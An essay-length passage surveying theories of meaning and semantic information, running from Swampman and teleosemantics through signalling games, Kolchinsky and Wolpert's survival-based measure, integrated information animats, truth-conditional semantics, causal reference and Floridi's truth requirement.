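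Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman's mental states have no content. Ludwig argues that if someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still be comfortable explaining what he did by citing his reasons, especially if we turned out to be that person. The claim is even harder to believe if Swampman is conscious, because when he looks at a tomato, it will presumably seem to him that something red is in front of him, and that seeming has content.

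Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is mistaken. People in 1700 might have thought there could be water without H₂O, but they would have been wrong, because water is H₂O. If having content is having a certain kind of history, then a Swampman with thoughts is just as impossible, even if we can easily imagine one. Papineau replies instead that his theory is about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. Critics doubt that a theory can explain what content is if it allows for content that its explanation doesn't cover.

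Other philosophers make function depend much less on history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have a function from the start. Shea's theory is in between, because it counts a system's own past survival as a source of function. Swampman would therefore begin to acquire contents once his behaviour had helped to keep him alive. He could also acquire some by learning, as the rat did.

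Swampman is a problem for SelfAwarePatterns too, though a smaller one. His brain has a past light cone like everything else, but nothing in it connects his "memories" with Davidson's childhood, so it seems right that they aren't memories of that childhood. It is much less obvious that he can't see the tomato, since light from it is affecting him now and he will use that light to guide his hand.

### Why is the map about the territory?

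Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, restates the central idea of these theories as the claim that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. He had been dissatisfied with the common comparison of beliefs to a map and the world to a territory, and wanted something more like a map that draws itself. An ordinary map has meaning because people draw it and read it, but their beliefs are what the comparison was supposed to explain.

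Demski's account also explains why the map is about the territory and not the reverse, which mutual information can't do because it is symmetric. In his account, the mapmaker changed the map to fit the territory. If she finds a bridge that her map doesn't show, she adds it to the map rather than changing the territory.

Demski prefers this to the view that a map is about whatever it fits best. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks she is in London may have detailed but entirely false beliefs about her surroundings. Those beliefs may fit some other city better than London, but they are still about where she is. Optimisation also separates what a symbol means from what one can infer from it. If someone tells you that your hair is a mess, you may conclude that he dislikes you, but if he chose the words only to describe your hair, they mean only that your hair is a mess.

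A commenter pointed out that we sometimes change the world to fit the words. When someone says "close the window", the listener changes the window, yet the words are about the window and not the other way round. Demski agreed that a full account has to cover this direction too. A theory like Papineau's can do this, because it defines a desire's content by the results the desire has the function of producing.

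Lies are harder to explain. A liar who says "I posted it yesterday" chose those words to produce a belief, and nobody optimised them for accuracy, but they still mean that he posted it yesterday. Demski suggests that we need several notions of meaning, including one that belongs to a community of speakers, who correct one another's use of words and try to keep the language reliable. In that sense, the liar's words have the meaning that the community maintains, whatever he uses them for.

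Another commenter raised a regress problem. To find out what the word "thermodynamics" refers to, we would have to know what the people who shaped the concept were trying to describe. That depends on the contents of their minds, so we would then have to ask what had shaped those, and so on. One reply was that some optimisation doesn't require a mind. Natural selection had no aims when it shaped the bee's dance, and rewards can reshape a rat's brain without anyone intending them to.

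This stops the regress only if a process without a mind can settle what it is optimising for. Selection seems able to do this with bees, since followers that flew to the wrong place brought back no nectar. But with the frog, selection rewarded catching dark spots along with eating flies, and the theory can't appeal to a mind to settle which of them was the goal.

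## Can the link between causes and effects be measured?

Suppose a greenhouse has a panel with two lamps. A rain gauge switches on the left lamp whenever it is raining. An hourly electronic coin toss decides whether the right lamp is on, and a motor closes the roof vents whenever that lamp is on. It rains half the time, independently of the coin toss. The panel then carries one bit of information about the weather and one bit about the vents, the maximum possible for each, even though the vents don't depend on the weather.

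Now an electrician connects the motor to the left lamp, so the vents close when it rains. The panel still carries one bit about the weather and one bit about the vents, so measuring each side separately can't distinguish a panel that works from one that doesn't. The information between the weather and the vents rises from zero to one bit, but this measure leaves out the panel. It would also be one bit if a hidden wire ran from the gauge to the motor, so a measure of the link has to include the weather, the panel and the vents.

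### Information that reaches a choice

Neuroscientists face the same problem when an animal responds to a stimulus S with a choice C, while they record some feature R of its brain activity. They want to know how much of R's information about the stimulus goes into the choice. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, defined a measure of this, called intersection information:

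I_II(S;R;C) = min{ SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C}) }

SI stands for shared information. SI(C:{S;R}) is the information about the choice that one could get from either the stimulus or the brain activity. SI(S:{R;C}) is the information about the stimulus that one could get from either the brain activity or the choice.

Taking the smaller of the two avoids counting information that the brain activity can't have passed on. Suppose an alarm sounds only when two independent switches are both up, and each is up half the time. Each switch carries about 0.31 bits about the alarm, and on the definition Pica and colleagues use, the switches share all of it, although neither carries any information about the other. If one switch were the stimulus, the other the brain activity, and the alarm the choice, SI(C:{S;R}) would be 0.31 bits. But SI(S:{R;C}) would be zero, because the brain activity carries no information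 about the stimulus, so the minimum would also be zero.

Intersection information can't exceed the information shared by any two of the three variables. For the original greenhouse panel it is zero, because the weather and the vents share no information. After the rewiring it is one bit.

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 neurons in rats that were telling textures apart with their whiskers. On average, the number of pulses a neuron fired and the exact timing of those pulses each carried a little under a hundredth of a bit about the texture. But the intersection information was about 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 bits for the number of pulses, which suggests that the rats made more use of timing. In mice that had to turn towards a sound, about 24% of the auditory cortex's information about the sound's location was also information about the turn. The figure was about 73% in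 the posterior parietal cortex, a region between the senses and movement.

The rats chose correctly in about 77% of trials, and the method depended on their mistakes. If a rat never made a mistake, its choice would always match the texture, so anything in its brain that carried information about the texture would carry the same information about the choice. All of that information would count as intersection information, whether or not the rat used it to choose.

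This measure gives only an amount of information. The bits are about texture because the experimenters chose texture as S. They could also compute a figure for the pressure on the whiskers, and if pressure and texture always varied together, the two figures would be equal.

### Lanterns in a steeple

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game in which a pattern comes to link a state of the world with an act. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, illustrate it with a story from the American Revolution. The sexton of Boston's North Church watched the British army and hung one lantern in the steeple if it was coming by land, and two if by sea. Paul Revere watched for the lanterns from the opposite shore and rode to give the warning. The sexton was the sender, Revere was the receiver, and both wanted the warning to be right. The reverse code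 would have worked as well if both had used it.

A sender and a receiver can develop a code without agreeing on one beforehand. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes a model in which the sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has an urn for each signal. Each urn starts with balls of two colours, one colour for each option. When a state comes up, the sender draws a ball from that state's urn to choose a signal, and the receiver draws from that signal's urn to choose an act. If the act suits the state, each adds another ball of the colour they drew to the urn they drew it from. Mathematicians have proved that the two develop a perfect code with probability 1 when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Each signal comes to prompt an act because the signal has tended to accompany the state that the act suits. This is the same as Dretske's relation, except that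 the sender also learns.

To measure the information in a signal, Skyrms looks at how much it changes probabilities. Suppose land and sea are equally likely, and the lanterns are right nine times in ten. One lantern raises the probability of land from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of sea from 0.5 to 0.1. The information it carries about the army's route is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

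and two lanterns carry the same amount. The lanterns also carry information about what Revere will do, which Skyrms measures in the same way. If Revere always follows them, they determine his warning and carry one bit about it, more than they carry about the army. If he ignores them, and always warns of a land attack or tosses a coin, they carry none.

| Revere's response | Lanterns and route | Lanterns and warning | Route and warning | Correct warnings |
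|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lanterns | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Ignores them | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Does the opposite | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 10% |

If Revere reads the code backwards, every figure stays the same except how often his warning is right. The intersection information is also 0.53 bits in both cases. Skyrms noticed that a sender and receiver can miscoordinate like this while their signals carry as much information as possible. He thinks information about the state is transmitted perfectly only if the receiver acts as he would if he had seen the state himself. This condition brings in the receiver's goals, just as theories of content had to bring in function.

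Skyrms's measure also has the limitation shown by the example of the referee's scoreboards. If the sexton's apprentice set out matching lanterns in the church cellar, where nobody else could see them, they would carry as much information about Revere's warning as the lanterns in the steeple. Calcott and colleagues therefore distinguish the information a signal carries about an act from the information that flows from the signal to the act. Intersection information doesn't measure this flow either, as Pica and colleagues acknowledge. Some neurons might have a high value only because their activity matches that of other neurons the animal uses.

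### Can a signal in the game be false?

In *The flow of information in signaling games*, Skyrms also defines a signal's content, not just how much information it carries. He generalises the philosopher's notion of a proposition, treating content as a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each state. For one lantern, the list is about +0.85 bits for land and −2.32 bits for sea. If the lanterns were never wrong, it would be +1 for land and minus infinity for sea, which amounts to the proposition that the army isn't coming by sea.

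But it is hard to see how this kind of content could be false. If one lantern never appears when the army comes by sea, its content rules out the sea and is always true. If one lantern sometimes appears in that case, its content is only that the sea is unlikely, which can still be true when the army does come by sea.

In *Propositional Content in Signalling Systems*, Jonathan Birch proposes looking at the information a signal would carry in the nearest stable arrangement where each state has its own signal. If the lanterns are right nine times in ten, the nearest such arrangement is presumably the perfect version of the sexton's code. One lantern then means that the army is coming by land, and it is false one time in ten. This gives a clear standard for error, but only if we can say which arrangement is nearest. If the lanterns were right only half the time, the code and its reverse would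 be equally near. Birch thinks his account would be difficult to apply to real signals.

A signal's information about states and its information about acts can also suggest different contents. Suppose the army has three equally likely routes, by land, by harbour and by river, and the sexton hangs two lanterns for either of the water routes. When Revere sees two lanterns, he can only guess which water route the army is taking, so he may as well always warn of the harbour. On Skyrms's definition, two lanterns mean "harbour or river", because they raise the probability of each from a third to a half. But Revere's warning succeeds only if the army comes by the harbour, so if a signal's content is the condition under which the receiver's response succeeds, two lanterns seem to mean "harbour".

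### Information that keeps a system going

In the lantern game, someone has to decide which warnings count as successes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to avoid this choice by considering only whether a system continues to exist. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to maintain its own existence.

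To measure how much semantic information a system has, we can scramble its correlations with its environment and see how well the system persists. Some birds hide food and remember where it is. If we moved these birds at random between forests, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of the birds would die within a year. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would last just as long. So the birds have semantic information about their surroundings and the rocks have almost none.

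Scrambling everything at once doesn't show which bits mattered. Suppose food is in one of two places, and an animal has one bit of information about which, along with 1,000 bits that don't affect its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider every way of merging states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart, and look for the one that removes the most information without affecting the system's persistence. In this case, it removes the 1,000 irrelevant bits and leaves the one about the food's location.

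They also work through a less obvious case. An agent lives in a row of five positions, with food equally likely to be at each. It starts in the middle, at position 3, with an accurate record of where the food is, and moves towards it. It can eat the food from one position away. If it goes without food for too long, it dies. The record carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits about the food. But if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it straight away, so it makes no difference if the record confuses these three. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and

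−(1/5) log₂(1/5) − (3/5) log₂(3/5) − (1/5) log₂(1/5) ≈ 1.37 bits

Merging any more would sometimes send the agent the wrong way. About 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are therefore semantic.

This method gives a content as well as an amount. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the content of a system's state as the probabilities of the environment's states, given that state, once unnecessary correlations are removed. If the agent's record is "2", "3" or "4", the food is then equally likely to be at any of those three positions, so each of these records means roughly that the food is within reach. A record of "1" still means that the food is at position 1. The content is only as precise as the agent needs it to be. But the method doesn't settle whether a frog's signal is about flies or dark spots if every state of its pond that has one also has the other.

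The theory doesn't depend on a system's history either. Swampman has semantic information from the moment he appears if scrambling the link between what he sees and what is in front of him would lower his chances of survival. A living pine has no semantic information in its old rings, because it would survive just as well if they no longer matched past rainfall. The blogger's formula still gives the rings a meaning, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert could only say that they might have one for somebody else.

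Their account of error is less successful. They say that a system misrepresents the world when its information makes it worse at surviving, like a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way. But that bacterium seems to misuse accurate information, like the Revere who reads the code backwards. Also, most errors are occasional mistakes by systems that benefit from their information overall. The bee's dance about the mown meadow, for example, is false even though dances usually help the hive. And because content here is again a set of probabilities, an unlikely outcome doesn't make that content false.

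It is also unclear how independent of an observer the measure is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by the system's entropy, because a living bacterium can be in far fewer states than the same atoms arranged at random. They admit that the scientist chooses this measure, but argue that this differs from choosing a goal, because the measure applies to any physical system and a system must exist to achieve almost anything else. Still, low entropy isn't the same as survival, since if every agent of some type froze solid in the same posture, they would have low entropy but be dead.

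The scientist also chooses the range of environments. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that hurricanes have little semantic information, because a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean will still be there an hour later. A hurricane moved to dry land would start to weaken.

Researchers have since computed the measure in other simulations. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) uses the transfer entropy from the environment to a foraging agent. Removing information did not affect the agent's survival down to a certain threshold, but below it every bit affected survival. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), a paper on molecular communication, simulates a cell that follows nutrients using up to nine receptors. Three receptors were enough to get all the relevant information where nutrients were scarcest, but the cell needed four where there were more nutrients,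 because a smaller number was easily saturated.

### Leverage without survival

In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) objects that information can be meaningful without helping anything survive. The Buddha's teachings changed many people's lives, but he might have lived just as long if he had remained an ordinary prince, and his line of descent probably ended with his son. Similarly, if a protein from an extinct plant turned out to destroy cancer cells, its sequence would matter enormously, though not to the plant's survival.

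This is a good objection to a general theory of meaning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could replace survival with another outcome, such as the spread of a teaching, but then somebody would have to choose the outcome, which they wanted to avoid.

Bartlett's alternative doesn't require an outcome that counts as success. One scrambles some of the information in a system and compares the futures that could follow with those that could have followed otherwise. If p gives the probabilities of the system's later states without scrambling, p̂ gives them with it, and Ω is the number of bits scrambled, then

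causal leverage density = D_JS(p ‖ p̂) / Ω

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how easily one could tell the two sets of probabilities apart. It is zero if they are identical and one bit if they don't overlap at all.

That upper limit has awkward consequences. If a single bit decides whether a government launches a missile, and scrambling reverses it, the two futures don't overlap, so the leverage density is 1. But if another bit decides whether a machine puts a pebble on the left or the right side of a locked drawer, reversing that bit also gives a leverage density of 1, provided our description of the world includes the pebble and nobody moves it. The measure therefore doesn't reflect how much the difference between two futures matters. And because the measure divides by the number of bits, scrambling a million-bit text can never give a leverage density above one millionth,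 however much the text has changed the world.

Bartlett recognises that someone has to choose the timescale and which information to scramble. Where nobody can scramble it, he suggests using statistics from different instances of a system, but these can't distinguish influence from correlation.

A bigger problem is that causal leverage density measures only how much a pattern affects other things, not what the pattern is about. In the original greenhouse, scrambling the right lamp changes the vents, so that lamp has leverage even though it records only a coin toss. Scrambling the left lamp, which does record the weather, has no effect on the vents.

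### Two simulated animals

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, looks at causes and effects inside a system. In its terms, a mechanism is one part of the system, or a group of parts. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, explains that a mechanism in a particular state m has cause information and effect information:

ci(m) = D( p(past | m), p(past) )
ei(m) = D( p(future | m), p(future) )

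D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Cause information is how much the mechanism's present state narrows down what the system's previous state could have been, and effect information is how much it narrows down the next one. The probabilities come from interventions, as they do for effective information, with every possible past state equally likely.

An AND gate switches on only if both inputs were on. If the gate is on, only one of the four possible input combinations could have caused it, so the gate has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of cause information when D is the Kullback–Leibler distance. If the gate is off, three of the four combinations remain possible, and it has only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. If a lamp copies the gate, the gate also has one bit of effect information, because its state determines whether the lamp will be on.

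The greenhouse panel has both kinds of information too. But the theory also includes a measure of what would be lost by dividing a mechanism into parts, and dividing the panel into two separate lamps loses nothing. The left lamp by itself has causes, but it had no effects before the rewiring. So under the theory, the panel wouldn't count as a single mechanism linking the weather to the vents.

Albantakis applied these ideas to simulated animals, or animats. Each lived in a small world where blocks fell diagonally, one at a time. Its task was to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. An animat could have two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements between them, each either on or off. At the start, none of these were connected. The animats evolved in 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, with random mutations, and those that did best left more offspring.

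By the end, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake. Six of these 13 had feedback connections. In the others, signals ran only one way, from the sensors towards the motors. Albantakis compares one animat of each type. Both solve the task perfectly, but they differ in integrated information (Φ), which is roughly the information a system loses when divided at its weakest point. A one-way network has a Φ of zero because some part of it is always unaffected by the rest. In the animat with feedback, two hidden elements affect each other and together have a Φ above zero. Albantakis concludes that only this animat contains something with a boundary of its own, and that the other is a series of switches that we happen to group together.

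One could instead measure how much information an animat's internal states carry about the blocks, beyond what its sensors carry at that moment. In a similar task, a larger version with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits. Albantakis objects that an investigator has to choose the features of the blocks in advance, so this information is meaningful to the investigator but not necessarily to the animat.

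She also argues that an animat can't find out what its own states mean. Certain neurons in the human brain respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but such a neuron receives only electrical pulses from other neurons, and nothing in those pulses identifies her. A system also can't compare its present state with all the others it might have been in, because it is only ever in one. She concludes that meaning for the system itself must come from "being" and not from "knowing", and that it consists in how the system's parts constrain one another.

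The argument shows that a neuron doesn't understand its inputs, but Millikan's and Shea's theories don't require it to. On those theories, both animats could have states about blocks, because selection shaped both to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Albantakis has to say that only one of them could have states that mean anything to it, although both behave perfectly.

Integrated information theory includes an account of content, but the content isn't about blocks. Albantakis thinks the two hidden elements could at best specify something like "this way, not that way", or "same" and "different". It is also unclear how such content could be wrong. If a faulty sensor put the animat into the state that a small block usually causes, its parts would constrain one another in the same way as when a block causes that state. The state would therefore have the same meaning for the animat, and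 nothing in that meaning would make the state a mistake about blocks.

The theory uses the idea of matching to connect a system's inner structure with the world. Albantakis expects evolution to make the causal structure of an organism fit that of its environment. The animats did evolve more integrated brains when they had a harder task that needed more memory. William Mayner, Bjørn Juel and Giulio Tononi have since developed the idea. They hold that a stimulus only triggers a state, whose meaning comes from the system's own connections, so an experience in a dream can mean the same as one caused by something outside. This explains how someone can dream of a cow when there isn't one. They measure matching by how rich and varied the structures triggered by an environment's stimuli are. But matching describes a system's fit with a whole environment over many stimuli, so it can be high even when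 someone mistakes a horse for a cow one night.

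## How does this differ from what linguists and logicians call meaning?

If you ask a linguist what "Porky grunts" means, she is more likely to describe how things would have to be for the sentence to be true than to tell you what caused it or what effects it has. This approach, called truth-conditional semantics, grew out of the work of the logician Gottlob Frege and is still one of the main ways of studying meaning in linguistics and philosophy.

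### Working out a sentence from its words

The example comes from Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*. "Porky" stands for a certain pig. "Grunts" doesn't stand for any one animal, so semanticists treat it as a function in the mathematical sense, which takes an input and returns an output. If the input is an animal that grunts, the output is "true", and otherwise it is "false". To get the value of the whole sentence, we apply the verb's function to the thing the name stands for:

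value of "Porky grunts" = grunts(Porky)

This is more useful for longer sentences, though it looks trivial here because we are using English to describe English. The meaning of "and" is a function that takes two truth values and returns "true" only if both are true. An adverb such as "loudly" takes one verb's function and returns another. Frege expected rules like these because we understand sentences we have never heard before, presumably by working them out from their words and how those words fit together.

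A truth value isn't a meaning, though, or all true sentences would mean the same thing. Lewis therefore considers what value a sentence would have in each possible situation. With two pigs, Porky and Petunia, there are four:

| Who grunts | "Porky grunts" | "Petunia grunts" | "Porky grunts and Petunia grunts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | false | false | false |
| Porky only | true | false | false |
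| Petunia only | false | true | false |
| Both | true | true | true |

Each column is what Lewis calls an intension. Someone who knows the column but hasn't visited the farm understands the sentence without knowing whether it is true. In the full theory, a situation also includes things like the time, place and speaker, because "I am Porky" is true only if Porky is speaking.

Lewis criticised linguists who explained a sentence's meaning by translating it into a code of "semantic markers". He argued that you could know the translation and still not know when the sentence would be true, just as you could if you were given a Latin translation but didn't know Latin.

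### Sense and reference

The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery, even though the two names stand for the same thing. Frege concluded that a name has both a reference, in this case the planet, and a sense, which is the way the name presents it.

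Belief reports make the argument stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who supposed that "has a heart" and "has kidneys" are true of exactly the same animals. "John believes that all animals with hearts have hearts" could then be true while "John believes that all animals with hearts have kidneys" is false, because John may know nothing about kidneys. If reference were all that mattered, swapping one phrase for the other couldn't change whether the report is true.

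Lewis's intensions can distinguish hearts from kidneys, because there could have been an animal with one and not the other. But a tautology is true in every situation, so all tautologies have the same intension, and Lewis thought it absurd to say that they all have the same meaning. He therefore included in a sentence's meaning the way it is built up and the intension of each part. This doesn't help with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" if, as Saul Kripke later argued, a name stands for the same object in every possible situation. The two names then have the same intension, and each is a single word, so there is no structure to distinguish them.

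### What words mean and why they mean it

Truth-conditional semantics assumes that "Porky" stands for Porky without explaining why it does. Lewis left that explanation out deliberately. He distinguished describing languages, as abstract systems that connect symbols with the world, from describing the psychological and social facts that make one such system the language of a population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these two tasks to those of an anthropologist studying table manners, who can describe which acts a community considers rude or ask how any set of rules comes to govern a community.

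Robert Stalnaker distinguishes descriptive theories, which describe what words mean, from foundational theories, which explain why words have those meanings. García-Carpintero, in *Foundational Semantics I*, illustrates the difference with David Kaplan's example of "ohsnay", which means snow in Pig Latin. It is a semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow, and a historical or sociological fact about Pig Latin explains why.

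The causal-informational account is a foundational theory, so it doesn't have to compete with truth-conditional semantics. It would be a poor descriptive theory. SelfAwarePatterns describes meaning as a relationship between past and future light cones, but we couldn't combine one such relationship for "Porky" with another for "grunts" to work out when "Porky grunts" is true. It is better to say that causes and effects give "Porky" its reference and "grunts" its function, and that the semanticist's rules combine these to give the sentence its truth conditions.

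The account's real competitors are other foundational theories. According to Donald Davidson, words mean what an interpreter would take them to mean when making the best overall sense of the speaker. García-Carpintero prefers the view that meanings depend on norms that speakers enforce among themselves. Scott Soames treats languages as abstract objects, like numbers, and thinks speakers' mental machinery is irrelevant to what linguists study. A causal theorist can welcome García-Carpintero's objection that many abstract languages would then fit the evidence equally well, and that facts about how children learn to speak can help us choose between them.

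The boundary isn't perfectly clear. Salis (2025), in *Model-Based Semantics*, mentions "notorious issues" in drawing it sharply. One example is Kripke's chain of speakers, which connects a name with its bearer. For Kaplan and Stalnaker, the chain explains why the name refers to its bearer but isn't part of what the name means. Other philosophers include the chain in the meaning, so that "Porky" means roughly "the pig at the start of this chain". Each kind of theory also constrains the other. If "seven" stands for a number on the best description of English, a causal theorist has to explain how a word could come to stand for one.

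### The Sun and tomorrow's weather

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives a detailed account of how causes determine what thoughts refer to in his 2012 post *Causal Reference*. Suppose that whenever you go outside, it is either bright and warm or dark and cool. To explain this, you imagine a hidden cause, "Sun", which is 1 when it is bright and 0 when it is dark. Yudkowsky argues that this idea corresponds to the actual sun, and not to an anteater in Venezuela, because if we trace the real causes of your sensations, we arrive at the sun. If the sun being in the sky has a 95% chance of making things look bright, then the sun being in the sky corresponds to 1 and not to 0.

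Matching a whole model with the world improves on theories that match one symbol with one cause. If your model also includes the light that travels from the sun to your eyes, "light" and "sun" correspond to different links in the real chain, which partly solves the distance problem. But a model with a single hidden cause could be about the sun's position, the Earth's rotation or the daylight outside, and we can't determine which by tracing causes.

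Yudkowsky also considers a spaceship that has crossed the cosmological horizon and can never affect us again. He argues that we can still refer to it because we can trace our memories back to its construction and our physics back to the regularity that matter doesn't vanish, which together lead to the ship.

The same method works for tomorrow's rain, which can't have caused today's forecast. Today's air pressure affects both, so we can reason back from the forecast to the present state of the atmosphere and then forward to the rain. This explains how a forecast can carry information about the future, but a sentence about the future doesn't have to carry any. If someone says "It will rain in Paris on 1 May 2090", her words mean that it will rain that day, even though they are no better correlated with rain then than with sunshine.

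A causal theorist should reply that the words got their meanings on other occasions. "Rain" is connected with past showers and "Paris" with the city, and people learned to use dates by keeping calendars. Rules of composition combine these meanings into the content of a sentence, so no single cause has to supply the whole content. I think this reply is right, but it makes the causal account depend on composition, so the theorist must also explain what makes a speaker's brain follow those rules and not slightly different ones.

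### Unicorns and Pegasus

Composition also helps explain what "unicorn" means, as it did with "Santa Claus", since a unicorn is roughly a horse with a horn on its forehead. In the semanticist's terms, "is a unicorn" is a function that returns "false" for every actual animal and "true" for some merely possible ones.

Kripke's view of unicorns is a problem for this reply. Suppose palaeontologists dug up the fossils of horned horses that no storyteller had ever known about. Kripke thought these animals would not be unicorns, because the stories had no connection with them, although they would be if "unicorn" just meant a horse with a horn. His reasoning should appeal to a causal theorist, since it resembles the reasoning about water on Twin Earth, where the liquid that people actually encountered determines what their word refers to. But if he is right, the word "unicorn", which has no unicorns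 in its history, doesn't seem to pick out any kind of animal, actual or possible.

Names are harder still, because "Pegasus" is supposed to stand for one particular winged horse. Lewis suggests leaving its intension undefined for the actual world. A causal theorist can explain why the name is empty, since the chain of speakers leads back to a storyteller, not a horse. The chain also distinguishes "Pegasus" from "Santa Claus", which has a different origin, but it doesn't explain what would make "Pegasus can fly" true.

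### One planet, two names

Venus is a cause of both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", so a theory based only on which object caused a word can't distinguish them. The best causal reply is that people learned of the planet by two routes, evening sightings and morning sightings. François Recanati has developed this idea into a theory of mental files, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A file stores what someone has learned through a certain channel, and it is about the object at the far end of that channel, even if everything in the file is wrong. An early astronomer had two files for Venus and didn't know they were about the same planet.

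It is hard to decide how many routes there are. Monday's and Tuesday's sightings of Hesperus involved different light, but the second sighting didn't require a new name. This seems to be because the astronomer treated both as sightings of one object, which is a fact about his reasoning rather than about the light.

Mental files also don't match the meanings of public words. In Kripke's example, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a statesman called Paderewski. They are the same man, but Peter assumes that politicians can't play the piano, so he opens two files. The name still has one meaning in English. Peter's files can explain why he isn't irrational, but they can't be the meaning he shares with everyone else who uses the name.

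### "And", and the number seven

A causal theorist has to rely on the role of "and" in thought to determine which truth function it stands for. But people don't always use the word as the truth table requires. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to participants a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. If "and" has its usual meaning, they were wrong, because Linda is a bank teller in every situation in which she is both. The usual view is that they made a mistake about probability, not that they meant something else by "and". So the theorist again needs a standard, such as function, to separate correct uses from mistaken ones.

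Numbers don't seem to cause anything, since nobody can intervene on the number seven and see what changes. Collections of seven things do have effects, and a child learns "seven" by counting them. But no one has ever counted 10¹⁰⁰ things, and the observable universe contains far fewer atoms than that. We understand that numeral because we know the rules for building numerals, which raises the question of what makes us follow one rule and not another.

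Kripke illustrated this question with an operation he called "quus". It gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all her past sums fit both operations. She would answer 125 to "68 + 57", which suggests addition. But her dispositions don't match addition perfectly, because some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, and she would make mistakes with others. Appealing to the function of her training doesn't obviously help, because every sum her teachers marked correct was also correct for quus. This is like the problem of the frog, whose history fits both flies and dark spots.

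Yudkowsky ends his post by asking where in a network of causes we could find the fact that 2 + 2 = 4. In a follow-up post, *Logical Pinpointing*, he proposes that mathematical reference works differently, through axioms that pick out the numbers. Three of these axioms are that every number has exactly one successor, no two numbers share a successor, and zero isn't the successor of anything. They exclude a number line that loops or stops, but they allow an extra chain of "numbers" that counting up from zero never reaches. To exclude this chain, he adds that any property which zero has, and which always passes from a number to its successor, belongs to every number. Being reachable from zero is such a property, so every number is reachable.

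A person's history explains why she uses these axioms, and logic determines what satisfies them, which is a natural division of labour. But the last axiom excludes the extra chain only if "any property" covers all properties, including ones her language can't express. Her contact with examples can't give the phrase that unlimited range, because she has met only a few properties. So the axioms pick out the numbers for someone who already has the logical concept of all properties, and the causal theorist still has to explain how she got it.

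### Meaning something by a drawing

Grice explained nonnatural meaning, the kind that words have, in terms of a speaker's intention to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. He contrasted a photograph with a drawing to show how this differs from natural meaning. Suppose you want a neighbour to believe that his fence has fallen down. A photograph of the fence will convince him even if he finds it in the street and has no idea you wanted him to see it. A drawing will convince him only if he realises you are trying to tell him something. The fallen fence shaped the photograph, but you could have made the same drawing while the fence was standing.

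Grice's theory is also foundational, since it explains the meaning of words and gestures by facts about minds. It could form part of a causal account if intentions can themselves be explained causally, and Papineau's treatment of desires suggests how. An intention's content would be the result it has the function of producing. The bus conductor, for example, would intend passengers to believe that the bus is full if the state that made him ring the bell has the function of producing that belief.

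This may work for a conductor who rings the bell every day. But people also form intentions that nobody has had before, such as the intention to convince a neighbour that a heron has eaten his goldfish. No earlier intention with that content has succeeded, so its function has to come from the parts of the thought and the way they combine. The theory then needs mental symbols for herons and goldfish, and a solution to the disjunction problem for each. Grice explains the meaning of words through the content of thoughts, which helps only if that content is easier to explain.

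Thoughts probably do not always come first, either. It is hard to see how anyone could intend to tell a colleague that interest rates will rise by a quarter of a point without having learned the language of finance. And a two-year-old who asks for milk probably has no intentions about whether her father recognises her intentions. Lewis's signalling games offer a simpler starting point, because a sender and a receiver can develop a code by trial and error without any intentions. Intentions of Grice's kind could come later, among creatures that already have some signals and thoughts.

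### Does information have to be true?

Floridi's definition of semantic information, as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data, requires truth because of a problem in an earlier theory. In 1952, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed that a sentence is more informative the less probable it is:

inf(s) = log₂ (1 / p(s))

Suppose rain and wind are independent and each has a probability of 1/2. "It is raining" then carries one bit, and "It is raining and windy" carries two. But "It is raining and not raining" has a probability of zero, so it carries infinite information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and said a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

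Floridi thinks the theory went wrong by ignoring truth. He measures how far a true statement is from an exact description of the situation, on a scale where an exact description has a distance Θ of 0 and a tautology has a distance of 1. The statement's informativeness is

ι = 1 − Θ²

so the exact description scores 1 and the tautology scores 0. Contradictions are false, so they contain no semantic information.

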